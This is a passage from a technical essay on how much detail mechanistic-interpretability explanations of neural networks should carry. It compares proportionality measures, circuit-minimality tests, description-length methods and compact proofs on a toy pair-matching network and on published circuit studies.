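PROP also works when merging values loses some information. Suppose the pigeon Sophie pecks at crimson with probability 0.9, and scarlet, crimson and blue are equally likely. The three-valued variable shares 0.79 bits with her pecking, and the two-valued variable "red or blue" shares 0.76. But the three-valued variable has much more surplus, so its PROP is only 0.45, compared with 0.68 for the two-valued one, and we should merge scarlet and crimson. If she pecks at only half of the crimson targets, PROP is 0.35 for three values and 0.31 for two, so we should keep crimson separate.

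These results are sensible, and nobody had to choose a penalty to get them, because PROP has one built in. Its denominator gives a missing bit and a surplus bit the same weight. This follows from taking a one-to-one relation as the ideal, but it is not obvious that everyone should accept equal weights. The doctor and the regulator who disagreed about cigarette brands would probably choose different weights from each other.

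*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* leaves the rate open. If X is a detailed cause and T a coarser version of it, the method looks for the T that minimises

I(X; T) − β · I(E; do(T))

I(X; T) is how much detail T keeps about X, and β sets how much more detail we will accept to gain one more bit of control over the effect. The paper's running example is a mouse gene with four sites that may each have a mutation. T should group the sixteen mutation patterns by their effect on body mass and ignore any correlation that arises only because wild and laboratory mice differ in both genes and weight.

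For the first pair of inputs, with the second held fixed, the three-valued variable scores 1.5 − β and the two-valued one scores 1 − β, where lower is better. The two-valued variable is better by half a bit whatever β is. Here β affects only whether to have a variable at all, since a variable with a single value scores 0 and is better if β is below 1. When merging values loses information, as it does with Sophie's crimson targets, β also affects how many values to keep.

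### What a higher-level cause cannot add

Gebharter and Eronen developed their measure for the older dispute about whether mental states can have causal powers that their neural realisers lack. In their model, a higher-level cause can affect anything only through its lower-level realiser, so it never shares more information with the effect than the realiser does. Once we know the realiser, the higher-level cause adds 0 bits of information about the effect.

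They conclude that a higher-level cause has no causal power beyond that of its realiser, even if it is more proportional. They also argue that if a good explanation is one that tells us how the effect would have differed under other conditions, proportionality is irrelevant to whether a higher-level explanation can be better in principle.

In one example, four equally likely low-level states produce the effect with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Merging the first two states into one and the last two into another raises PROP from 0.069 to 0.085. The merged variable is more proportional, but it shares only 0.16 bits of information with the effect, down from 0.19.

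On this view, a higher-level explanation is at best as informative as a lower-level one, which happens when Woodward's conditional irrelevance holds. Gebharter and Eronen point out that without a requirement against surplus values, (P*) amounts to choosing the most specific cause.

They doubt that conditional irrelevance is common in brains. The condition fails if one neural realiser of a mental state leads to another mental state with probability 0.70 and a second does so with probability 0.69. This is a good objection to List and Menzies's claim that most higher-level causes are realisation-insensitive, but it is a weak reason to avoid the coarse variable. If the two realisers are equally common, merging them loses less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

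The result about causal power is also no argument against using a coarse algorithm to explain a network. Gebharter and Eronen set aside practical advantages, such as being easier to understand or compute with, and those are the main reasons for wanting an algorithm when we already have the weights. Their analysis does rule out defending the two-valued B₁ by claiming that we learn more about the answer from it than from the activations.

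### A cause that shares no information

So far we have held the second pair fixed. Suppose it now varies and is "same" half the time. Whatever value B₁ has, the answer is then "match" half the time, so B₁ shares 0 bits with the answer. PROP is 0 for both the two-valued and the three-valued version, so all the entropy of each (1 bit for the first, 1.5 bits for the second) counts as surplus. A neuron with no outgoing connections would also have a PROP of 0. A measure on single pairs of causes and effects can therefore fail to distinguish a joint cause from a part that has no effect.

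Pocheville and colleagues show that a variable passes Woodward's weak test for causation exactly when its specificity is above zero. B₁ passes the test because changing it changes the answer whenever B₂ stays the same. The equivalence must therefore apply with other causes held fixed, as they are in Bourrat's statement of the test.

We can fix this by measuring what B₁ adds once we know B₂:

I(E; do(C) | do(Z)) = H(E | do(Z)) − H(E | do(C), do(Z))

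Gebharter and Eronen use this formula to ask what a higher-level cause adds to its realiser, but Z can also be another part of the algorithm. When Z is B₂, each version of B₁ shares 1 bit with the answer. The surplus is again 0 for the two-valued version and 0.5 for the three-valued one. The disconnected neuron still shares no information with the answer.

Treating B₁ and B₂ as a single cause would not work as well. Together, the two-valued versions have 2 bits of entropy and share 1 bit with the answer, which leaves a surplus of 1 bit even though neither variable has needless values. The single variable for the whole hidden layer has no surplus and a PROP of 1, so these measures don't show which variables to keep separate either.

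None of these measures detects surplus mapping. The rival algorithm that compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄ has two variables with two values each, and on random inputs it gets the same scores as the original circuit. The 4,080 specially chosen entries in its alignment map don't affect its scores, because the measures use only the values of the algorithm's variables, not the rules that map activations to those values.

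### Bits in neural networks

Researchers have used related measures on networks, but apparently not to evaluate the level of detail of a high-level algorithm. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020), Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel measured the *effective information* of a layer. They set all its units to random values, sorted the activations into bins, and calculated how much information the next layer carried about those values. They also calculated *degeneracy*, the information lost because several connections feed into the same units.

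In small networks that classified flowers or handwritten digits, effective information changed most when the network's errors were falling fastest. Layers that the network did not need changed very little during training. The method describes connections between layers without comparing them to an algorithm, so we cannot use it to judge whether an algorithm's variables are too fine. Its random values also put a layer into states that no input produces, such as (1, 1) in the first pair's units. The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Even after shrinking the digit images to 25 pixels, Mattsson and colleagues used ten million random samples.

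*Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018) comes closer to evaluating explanations. It compares hidden neurons in networks trained on a particle-physics task with variables that physicists devised for the same task. Its score is the mutual information between a neuron X and a physicists' variable Y, divided by √(H(X)H(Y)). The score equals 1 when X and Y each determine the other. It comes from observing the network without intervening on it, so a high value doesn't show that the network uses the variable.

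This score also compares the variable with the activations, whereas a measure of proportionality has to compare it with the *effect*. If we applied the score to h₁ and h₂ together, the three-valued B₁ would score 1, because it has one value for each activation pattern. The two-valued B₁ would score only 0.82, because it leaves out which input is larger. That detail is surplus, since it makes no difference to the effect.

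Measuring the surplus would take little extra compute once an algorithm has passed the test. If IIA is 100%, the algorithm's output matches the network's for every tested swap, so a researcher can calculate the surplus from the algorithm's mechanisms and the intervention distribution, without running the network again.

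## Whether requiring minimal circuits removes superfluous detail

Few interpretability researchers measure surplus bits, but many require explanations to be *minimal*. They usually apply this requirement to circuits, meaning subsets of a network's components and connections that supposedly carry out a task, rather than algorithms like the pair-matching circuit. Requiring minimality should remove surplus parts, such as a neuron with no outgoing connections, but it is less clear that it removes surplus values.

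### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small names the recipient in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi's mango. The circuit it describes consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others stop later heads from attending to it, and *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output.

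To run the circuit on its own, the researchers freeze every other head at its average activation over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The average contains no information about which name occurs twice, but it preserves general facts, such as that the head is handling a name. F(C) is the average strength of the circuit's preference for the right name over the wrong one. If M is the full model, and C∖K is the circuit with the heads in K frozen as well, the criteria are:

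- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- *Minimality*: for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K of its other heads for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness in this sense is weaker than fidelity because it compares two averages, which can agree even if the circuit and the model differ on individual sentences.

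The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the model's performance. The circuit seemed complete when Wang and colleagues froze random sets of heads, or one type of head at a time, in both the circuit and the full model. But when they searched for the worst set to freeze, the two scores differed by 3.09, almost as much as the full model's original score. Every head met the minimality criterion, although they accepted effects as small as 1% of the original score. The count of 26 heads also leaves out the MLP layers, which they kept active in every test. The model cannot do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

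### Parts with a backup

The definition of minimality lets us choose K because some heads have backups. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. In a simple removal test, the name movers would have seemed hardly to matter, although they do most of the copying in ordinary runs.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that contains two identical parts, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either of them works. Removing either part alone makes no difference, so each looks unnecessary. But if we first remove C₂ by putting it in K, removing any component of C₁ makes the model fail. The same is true of C₂ if we first remove C₁, so every component passes the minimality test. A circuit that contains only C₁ is faithful but not complete, because removing C₁ makes the circuit fail while the full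 model still works.

The 26 heads include eight backups. A smaller circuit without the backups, and without some heads that work against the right answer, was only 0.1 away from the full model's score, which makes it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. The backups seem like needless detail if we only want to know how the undamaged model answers, but we have to include them to predict what happens when someone disables the name movers.

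### Removing one connection at a time

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents stricter criteria as statistical tests. A circuit passes the *equivalence* test if it is about as likely to do better than the full model on a random input as to do worse. It passes the *independence* test if the rest of the model performs no better or worse on inputs where the full model does well than on other inputs. It passes the *minimality* test if it has no unnecessary connections.

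For the minimality test, they measure how much the circuit's score changes, on average, when they remove a connection e:

δ(e, C) = average of |s(C) − s(C without e)|

Removing a connection is likely to change the circuit's score somewhat even if the connection is useless, so the researchers compare the change with those from random removals. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and record the change, repeating this at least 1,000 times. A connection counts as necessary if removing it changes the score by a larger amount than 90% of these random removals do. The circuit fails if any of its connections clearly falls short of this threshold.

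They tested six circuits from earlier research.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits, built into the model by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing repeated text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in a Python function's documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Recipient's name (Wang and colleagues) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
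| Greater-than (ending a war after the year it began) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the recipient circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

So the recipient circuit passes one test of minimality and fails another. These results are consistent because Wang and colleagues remove whole heads and may remove others first, whereas Shi and colleagues remove single connections and leave the rest of the circuit intact. A necessary head can have unnecessary connections. A connection can also fail Shi and colleagues' test because a backup compensates when it is removed. In the model with two identical parts, for example, a circuit containing both would fail even though the model uses both.

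Removing one part at a time can also make useless parts look necessary. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit *locally minimal* if it has no single removable component, *subset-minimal* if it has no removable group of components, and *cardinally minimal* if no smaller faithful circuit exists. In their example, a circuit's output is 1 if an odd number of its three components are 1. The second and third always have the same value, so they cancel out. Removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves its output unchanged.

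The pair-matching network has the same problem. Suppose we remove a unit by freezing it at its average over the 16 inputs. The average of g₃ is 0.5, so if only the second pair differs, the output becomes ReLU(1 − 0.495 − 0.99) = 0, which is wrong. Freezing g₄ alone causes the corresponding error when only the first pair differs. But if we freeze both, they always subtract 0.99 in total, and the network gives its original outputs on all 16 inputs. All eight hidden units therefore look necessary when we test them one at a time, even though we can remove g₃ and g₄ together. The result also depends on how we remove a unit, because the network still gives every right answer if we set g₃ alone to 0.

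### Scoring size and faithfulness together

All these tests need a cutoff for how large an effect has to be. Researchers have not agreed on a standard, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still list evaluation among its open problems. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid choosing one circuit size by scoring a method at many sizes. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

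f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures the preference between two answers, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. A circuit that recovers none of the network's preference has a faithfulness of 0, and one that matches it has a faithfulness of 1. Each method has to find circuits Cₖ at ten sizes, where k is the share of the network's connections, from 0.1% to 100%. There are two scores:

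CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD increases with any departure from the full model's behaviour, even if the circuit performs better, so a lower CMD is better.

Random circuits in the language models had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75. The best method overall, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on the recipient task and 0.22 on the hardest science questions. Some methods therefore find much better circuits than chance.

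However, CMD barely distinguishes one small circuit from another, because half of the integral covers circuits with more than half of the connections. Suppose one method finds perfect circuits at every size from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and another recovers nothing below 1% but is perfect from there. The second method needs circuits ten times as large, but its CMD is only about 0.007 higher. A table with two decimal places would hardly show this difference, but whether a circuit has a hundred connections or a thousand matters a great deal to someone trying to understand it.

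The benchmark also has a separate track for high-level variables, such as whether to carry the one in an addition, which it mostly scores by IIA. So Mueller and colleagues take size into account when they score components but not when they score variables, and neither track penalises a variable for having too many values.

### Minimal parts with surplus values

If we set removed units to 0, the pair-matching network has a unique smallest circuit, made up of h₁ to h₄, g₁ and g₂. When only the first pair differs, g₁ is the only unit that can make the output positive, and it needs h₁ for one direction of the difference and h₂ for the other. The same is true of g₂, h₃ and h₄ for the second pair. Requiring a minimal circuit therefore removes exactly the two surplus units.

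But the surplus values remain. Both the two-valued and the three-valued B₁ describe this circuit correctly. To get from the three-valued version to the two-valued one, we have to merge values. We can't do it by deleting a unit, because h₁ and h₂ are both necessary.

The recipient circuit has a similar gap. The heads that suppress the repeated name send two signals, one for the name itself and one for its position in the sentence. The minimality score shows only that the heads matter, so Wang and colleagues had to alter the signals separately to find out that position matters more.

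Work on sparse models comes closer to testing for surplus values. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits' components are single neurons or channels, which are much smaller than attention heads. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

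One of these circuits determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. It has only 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues also tried to *binarise* their circuits by restricting every component to two values. If a circuit still does its task, any finer differences in activation were surplus. This often worked, though the results were noisy. But when the total number of parameters was fixed, allowing fewer non-zero weights made circuits smaller but generally harder to binarise. A model can apparently compensate for having fewer parts by using more values in each, so minimising the number of parts could even make surplus values more likely.

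A circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two shows how difficult it can be to choose the values. One component has three meaningful levels of activation: outside any list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. The next attention head treats the first two levels alike, so this decision doesn't require distinguishing them. "Nested" and "not nested" might therefore seem to be the right two values.

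However, the component's activation is an average over the preceding text, so it weakens as a nested list gets longer. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would wrongly use one bracket after very long nested lists, and it did. "Nested" therefore has a determinate effect only if we limit the length of the lists. The researchers found this by working out what the component computes, which they could not have learned from a list of necessary components.

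They also had to merge some components by hand, because their automatic search can only delete them. In the bracket circuit, a later layer mostly amplified a signal from an earlier one, so they removed the later layer and strengthened the earlier signal to compensate. They warn that merging can hide real structure, and they checked that the two signals were redundant.

These circuits are unusually detailed, but they don't fully pass causal scrubbing, which requires activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike weights in ordinary models. This makes very detailed explanations possible, but those explanations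 aren't necessarily proportionate.

### Does the smallest circuit give a unique explanation?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit very small networks perfectly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each gave every right answer on their own. Each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also tested two algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%.

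As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the sparsest circuit would solve the problem. They ask why one extra component should be enough to dismiss a completely different explanation, and report that choosing the simplest did not leave a single explanation in their experiments.

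Their appendix describes another network for the same task, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. It lists all 24 interpretations of one of the sparsest circuits, and these differ less than one might expect from their number. The thresholds in the list imply that each hidden unit has three levels of activation. The level of a first-layer unit, for example, depends on whether zero, one or two inputs are 1. But Méloux and colleagues allow only two-valued variables, so every interpretation has to merge two of the levels.

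There are six workable ways to merge the levels across the circuit. Each comes with four choices of logic gates, which differ only on combinations of values that no ordinary input produces. Three-valued variables would cover all six ways. So the 24 interpretations have the same parts and differ mainly in their level of detail, which a smaller circuit would not settle.

Interchange interventions can produce some of the missing combinations, so they rule out more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues used IIA on this network, only four of 56 candidate formulas passed, with 12 alignments among them. The two shortest formulas are the same algorithm with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. It checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the results. Choosing the smallest explanation therefore leaves one algorithm but doesn't determine where the network implements it, because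 either of two units in the first layer can serve as "at least one".

The evidence from language models is mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible circuits that some very different ones produce nearly the same output. The small difference in output doesn't change the answer if the model scores that answer well above the alternatives. The result concerns faithful circuits in general, so there could still be a unique smallest one.

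*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found this in six language models with 144 heads each. In each model, one candidate set of heads reached an interchange accuracy above 90% with fewer heads than any other that did. In five of the models, this set was a pair, and it was the only one of the 10,296 possible pairs to exceed 90%.

This is good evidence that the smallest circuit can be unique, at least when the components are whole heads and the cutoff is fixed. But the size of the circuit can depend on the cutoff. With the cutoff at 95% accuracy, the best pair of heads crossed it twice during training, while accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. Even a unique pair doesn't determine an explanation's level of detail, because each head outputs a whole vector, and we would still need to know which differences between those vectors affect the answer.

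## Description length as a reason to prefer a coarser explanation

A minimal circuit can keep surplus values because minimality depends on the number of parts, not on how much detail each part carries. The number of bits needed to write down the whole explanation depends on both. Under the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, we choose the explanation that takes the fewest total bits to state and to correct its errors. *Inferring Causal Direction from Observational Data* (2020) describes this as a two-stage code, in which a sender first transmits a hypothesis and then only the data's deviations from its predictions.

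A coarser variable usually takes fewer bits to describe, but describing the network's behavior in terms of it may take more. Since both lengths are in bits, we can add them without first deciding how much fidelity to give up for a simpler variable.

### Counting table entries

We can measure the length of each description of the pair-matching network by writing each mechanism as a table and counting the bits needed to specify its entries. An entry with two possible values takes 1 bit, and one with three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

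- **Two-valued variables.** The table for B₁ has a row for each combination of A₁ and A₂, so it takes 4 bits. B₂ and C take 4 bits each as well, which makes 12.
- **One-step table.** There are 16 inputs with a 1-bit answer each, which makes 16.
- **Three-valued variables.** B₁ and B₂ have four rows of 1.58 bits each, and C needs nine rows of 1 bit, which makes 21.7.

All three descriptions give the right answer on every input, so none needs added length to correct errors, and the two-valued circuit is the shortest. But this comparison leaves out the length of the alignment map. On ordinary inputs, the two hidden units for each pair have three possible states, and we have to specify which value each state counts as. The one-step table has no inner variables, so it needs no map.

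| Description | Algorithm | Alignment map | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued variables | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| One-step table | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Three-valued variables | 21.7 | 9.5 | 31.2 |

The needlessly fine version is longer than a coarser one whether or not we count the map, because its extra values lengthen both the algorithm and the map. Once we include the map, however, a different description becomes the shortest, the one that leaves out everything between input and output.

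This happens only because the task has just 16 input combinations, too few for the intermediate steps to save more bits than they add. If each input is instead a digit from 0 to 9, the one-step table has 10,000 rows. The two-valued circuit needs 100 rows for each of B₁ and B₂ and four for C, or 204 bits. Each pair of hidden units now has 19 states, one for each difference from −9 to 9, so the map adds 38 bits, for a total of 242. The three-valued circuit takes 386 bits.

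### Pricing an error

MDL trades detail against error. In the earlier example, the pigeon Sophie pecks at every scarlet target but only 90% of crimson ones. Stating a pecking rate to the nearest per cent takes about 7 bits. Merging scarlet and crimson into "red" saves one rate, but it predicts her pecks slightly less well, so recording them takes 0.035 more bits per trial. "Red" therefore gives the shorter description for up to about 200 trials, after which separate rates give a shorter one. If she pecked at only half of the crimson targets, separate rates would give the shorter description after 34 trials.

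Under MDL, the right level of detail therefore depends on how much data the explanation has to cover, rather than on how much error we accept. As the data grow without limit, including any distinction that affects the pecking rate eventually shortens the total description. MDL then leaves out only the distinctions that make no difference, as the strict reading of proportionality does. But we can run a network as many times as we like, so the amount of data is itself a choice.

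### The choice of language

The totals also depend on the language in which we write the explanation. The tables for B₁, B₂ and C all test whether two values are equal, and so does the map. Suppose our code lets us store one "same or different" routine and then spend 1 bit, wherever another table is due, to say whether to reuse the stored one. The two-valued circuit now takes 4 bits for the routine and 4 for its reuse, or 8 in total, including the map. The three-valued circuit can also reuse a table, but it still takes 19.3 bits, and the one-step table takes 16 as before. (Stating which variables feed into which would add a few bits to both circuits.)

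Another language could reverse this result. With binary inputs, the pairs match exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a language with a short command for testing whether a number is even might make the one-step description the shortest. The choice of language matters less for long descriptions, because switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can easily exceed the difference of a few bits between descriptions of small circuits.

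The three-valued circuit has a longer description than the two-valued one under all of these codes, which is somewhat reassuring. MDL is more reliable for removing surplus values than for choosing between descriptions with different variables.

### Describing activations

Interpretability researchers have applied the principle to *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few *features*, directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually prefer an autoencoder that uses few features at a time, but they can nearly always reduce that number by making the dictionary bigger and its entries more specific.

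Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits instead. They imagine sending a friend the active features and their strengths, along with a decoder that turns these back into activations. Among the autoencoders whose error stays within some tolerance, they choose the one that needs the fewest bits. So they don't price errors in bits, and someone still has to set the tolerance. The cost for each token is at most about

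L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, B the bits for each feature's strength, and D the size of the dictionary.

For one layer of GPT-2, a typical autoencoder has 65 active features out of 25,000. At 7 bits per feature strength, describing them takes 1,405 bits per token, while sending the layer's 768 activations directly would take 5,376. A dictionary could instead have an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the 7 bits by log₂ of the dictionary size instead of adding the two. Their formula gives about 2,006. The typical autoencoder still has the shortest description, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

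This calculation leaves out the length of the decoder because the decoder is sent only once, however much data there is. That is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 features, but not for one with an entry for every possible input. The detail of that larger dictionary is in the decoder, where it isn't counted, much as the detail of a contrived algorithm is in the alignment map.

Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of many sizes to the same level of error and compared the features.

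- The largest dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits from the training images.
- The smallest had features that looked like dots or fragments.
- The shortest description lay in between, with features that looked like pen strokes and could appear in several different digits.

Whole digits are too specific to reuse, and fragments are so small that each image needs a lot of them.

Counting bits also limits *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose A and B are yes-or-no features that are each present half the time. Replacing them with "A only", "B only" and "both" always lowers the average number of active features. But if A and B are independent, it lengthens the description from 2 bits to 2.43, so we should not split them. We should split them if they occur together 45% of the time, because the description then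 shrinks to 1.57 bits.

This method penalizes surplus parts, in the form of unnecessary features. It penalizes surplus values only if we measure the error by its effect on the model's output, which Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow. In the pair-matching network, reconstructing h₁ and h₂ requires knowing which input is larger, and the description takes 1.5 bits per pair. If we measure the error at the output instead, (1, 0) can replace (0, 1) without any loss, and 1 bit is enough.

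### Describing weights

Another line of work describes a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, observe that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. They split the weights into *components*, each with a value for every weight in the network, and train the components to have three properties.

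- *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the original weights. This is not the same as fidelity, which concerns interventions.
- *Minimality*: the network needs as few of them as possible to produce its output on any one input.
- *Simplicity*: each component spans as few layers as possible, and has as low a *rank* as possible in each. (A matrix of rank one reads a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output.)

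The researchers tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In a network that represents 40 features in 10 dimensions, the method found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6% too small. In another network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, it found a component for each function, although some components also included part of a second function.

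The method needs a good guess at how many components to use at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid the guess by training a function to predict how much of each component the network can do without on a given input. They check the predictions by removing random amounts of the supposedly unnecessary components. On the network with 100 functions, the earlier method splits the last matrix into 100 components, while the later one treats it as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the first result came from a bad guess. Even in a toy network, then, asking for short descriptions did not by itself settle the level of detail.

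Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to parts of GPT-2 small in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then applied a new version to a whole language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into rank-one parts. About 10,000 parts were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. In a separate comparison, they varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The dictionaries of two rival methods kept growing as more space became available. This is good evidence that the method does not split parts merely because more are available.

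The short description loses a lot of fidelity. When the researchers kept only the parts that mattered for each token, the model predicted text only about as well as the original model did 12% of the way through its training.

They can also merge parts into groups by description length. Each time the model uses a group, the cost is

log₂ k + α × rank

where k is the number of groups and α is the price of complexity within a group. Suppose there are 1,024 groups, and two groups of rank one occur equally often. If each is in use half of the times that the other is, merging them shortens the description when α is below 5. If the overlap is 90%, the limit is 45. If they always occur together, we should merge them at any price. The researchers have to choose α themselves, so this is another trade-off with an unspecified price.

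Parameter decomposition penalizes unnecessary parts and complexity within a part. It doesn't penalize distinguishing more values than necessary, because a rank-one part can pass on a number with any amount of detail. It also doesn't penalize the size of the network that predicts which parts matter on each input. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that this network has over 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

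### Three kinds of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give description length a place in a wider account of what makes an explanation good. They draw their list of virtues from the philosophy of science. It includes accuracy, success on new data, unifying different observations and appealing to general laws. They divide simplicity into three kinds:

- *parsimony*, the number of things an explanation mentions
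- *conciseness*, its length in bits
- *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that generates it.

The distinction matters for grain. The two-valued and three-valued circuits have the same number of variables, so parsimony cannot separate them, but conciseness can.

Another of their virtues is being *hard to vary*. An explanation has it if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

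where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. If we use base-2 logarithms and measure complexity in bits, this is the two-part code with its sign reversed, since the bits that the data still need are −log₂(accuracy). The three-valued B₁ is easy to vary in this sense, because we can merge "first larger" and "second larger" and get a simpler explanation that is just as accurate. So the framework does count surplus values as a fault.

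Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that work on circuits gives simplicity only moderate weight, and they are more hopeful about methods that use proof length. They leave open which measure of simplicity is right for interpretability.

### Short codes that ignore the mechanism

A description can be short without including what causes the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that compressing a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand. In the pair-matching task, the rival algorithm that compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄ takes 12 bits to describe, the same as the original, although the network never makes those comparisons.

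Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worse case for parameter decomposition. For every input, we could invent a simple component that produces the right output, and treat all the other components as unnecessary for that input. One last component would make up the difference between the sum of these components and the original weights. The result would be faithful, minimal and simple by the definitions above, but also a giant lookup table. We could construct the components for each input without looking inside the network.

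They reply that a short description is not enough. It must also be possible to remove any subset of the unnecessary parts without disrupting the output. The lookup table fails this test because components invented for other inputs would disrupt the output if left in. The researchers test the worst combinations they can find, but they don't demand complete success, since an adversary could combine many harmless bits of noise into a large error. Their own decomposition holds up moderately well against a brief search for bad combinations but fails badly against a long one.

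Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead require an explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations at each layer. Taken literally, this would favour the three-valued B₁, which determines the activations of h₁ and h₂ exactly. The requirement protects against false mechanisms but removes the reason to prefer a coarser explanation.

A better way to connect MDL with causes is to include the results of interventions in the data. *Inferring Causal Direction from Observational Data* uses only observations, so it relies on the assumption that data are easier to compress in the true causal direction. In a network, we can intervene. Suppose the description of the pair-matching network must also give the answer for each of the nine states that swaps can produce in the first hidden layer. If we write every table separately, the two-valued circuit and its map still take 18 bits, because they already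 predict all nine answers. The one-step table doesn't mention the hidden layer, so we must add the nine answers at 1 bit each, for a total of 25 bits. The rival algorithm has no workable map on this layer, so it also needs the nine extra bits and takes 21. The three-valued circuit stays at 31.2 bits. The shortest description is now the two-valued circuit, which is coarse and also identifies the right intermediate steps.

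In a network that keeps all the information in its inputs, the rival does have a map. Listing the map's 4,080 specially chosen entries would take at least 1 bit each, so MDL can penalize surplus mapping, which the measures based on entropy could not. The penalty again depends on the language. A flexible enough language could replace the list with one short rule, "choose unused activations that lead to the answer the rival predicts". To keep the rival's description long, we would have to forbid the map from using the algorithm's predictions, and that restriction comes from a view about what a map may do, not from counting bits.

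## Compact proofs as a test of explanatory economy

We can also measure an explanation's economy by how much work it saves in proving something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the bound *tight*, meaning close to the true accuracy. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes interpretability as "compressing explanations of large models".

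Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any network of the same design, this number is never higher than the true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the program's calculations, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs. A program that always outputs 0% gives a very short proof, but its bound is useless. The *brute-force* proof runs the network on every input, so its bound is exact but the proof is very long. A good explanation should give a bound well above 0% with much less computation than brute force.

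### Treating many cases at once

Suppose the inputs to the hand-built pair-matching network are digits from 0 to 9. Brute force takes 10,000 runs, but knowing the mechanism allows a shorter proof:

1. Run the first hidden layer on the 100 possible first pairs and the 100 possible second pairs. Each pair's two activations add up to 0 if its digits are equal, and to between 1 and 9 if they differ.
2. Call the two sums s and t. Nothing else about the first hidden layer affects the output, which is ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99(s + t)).
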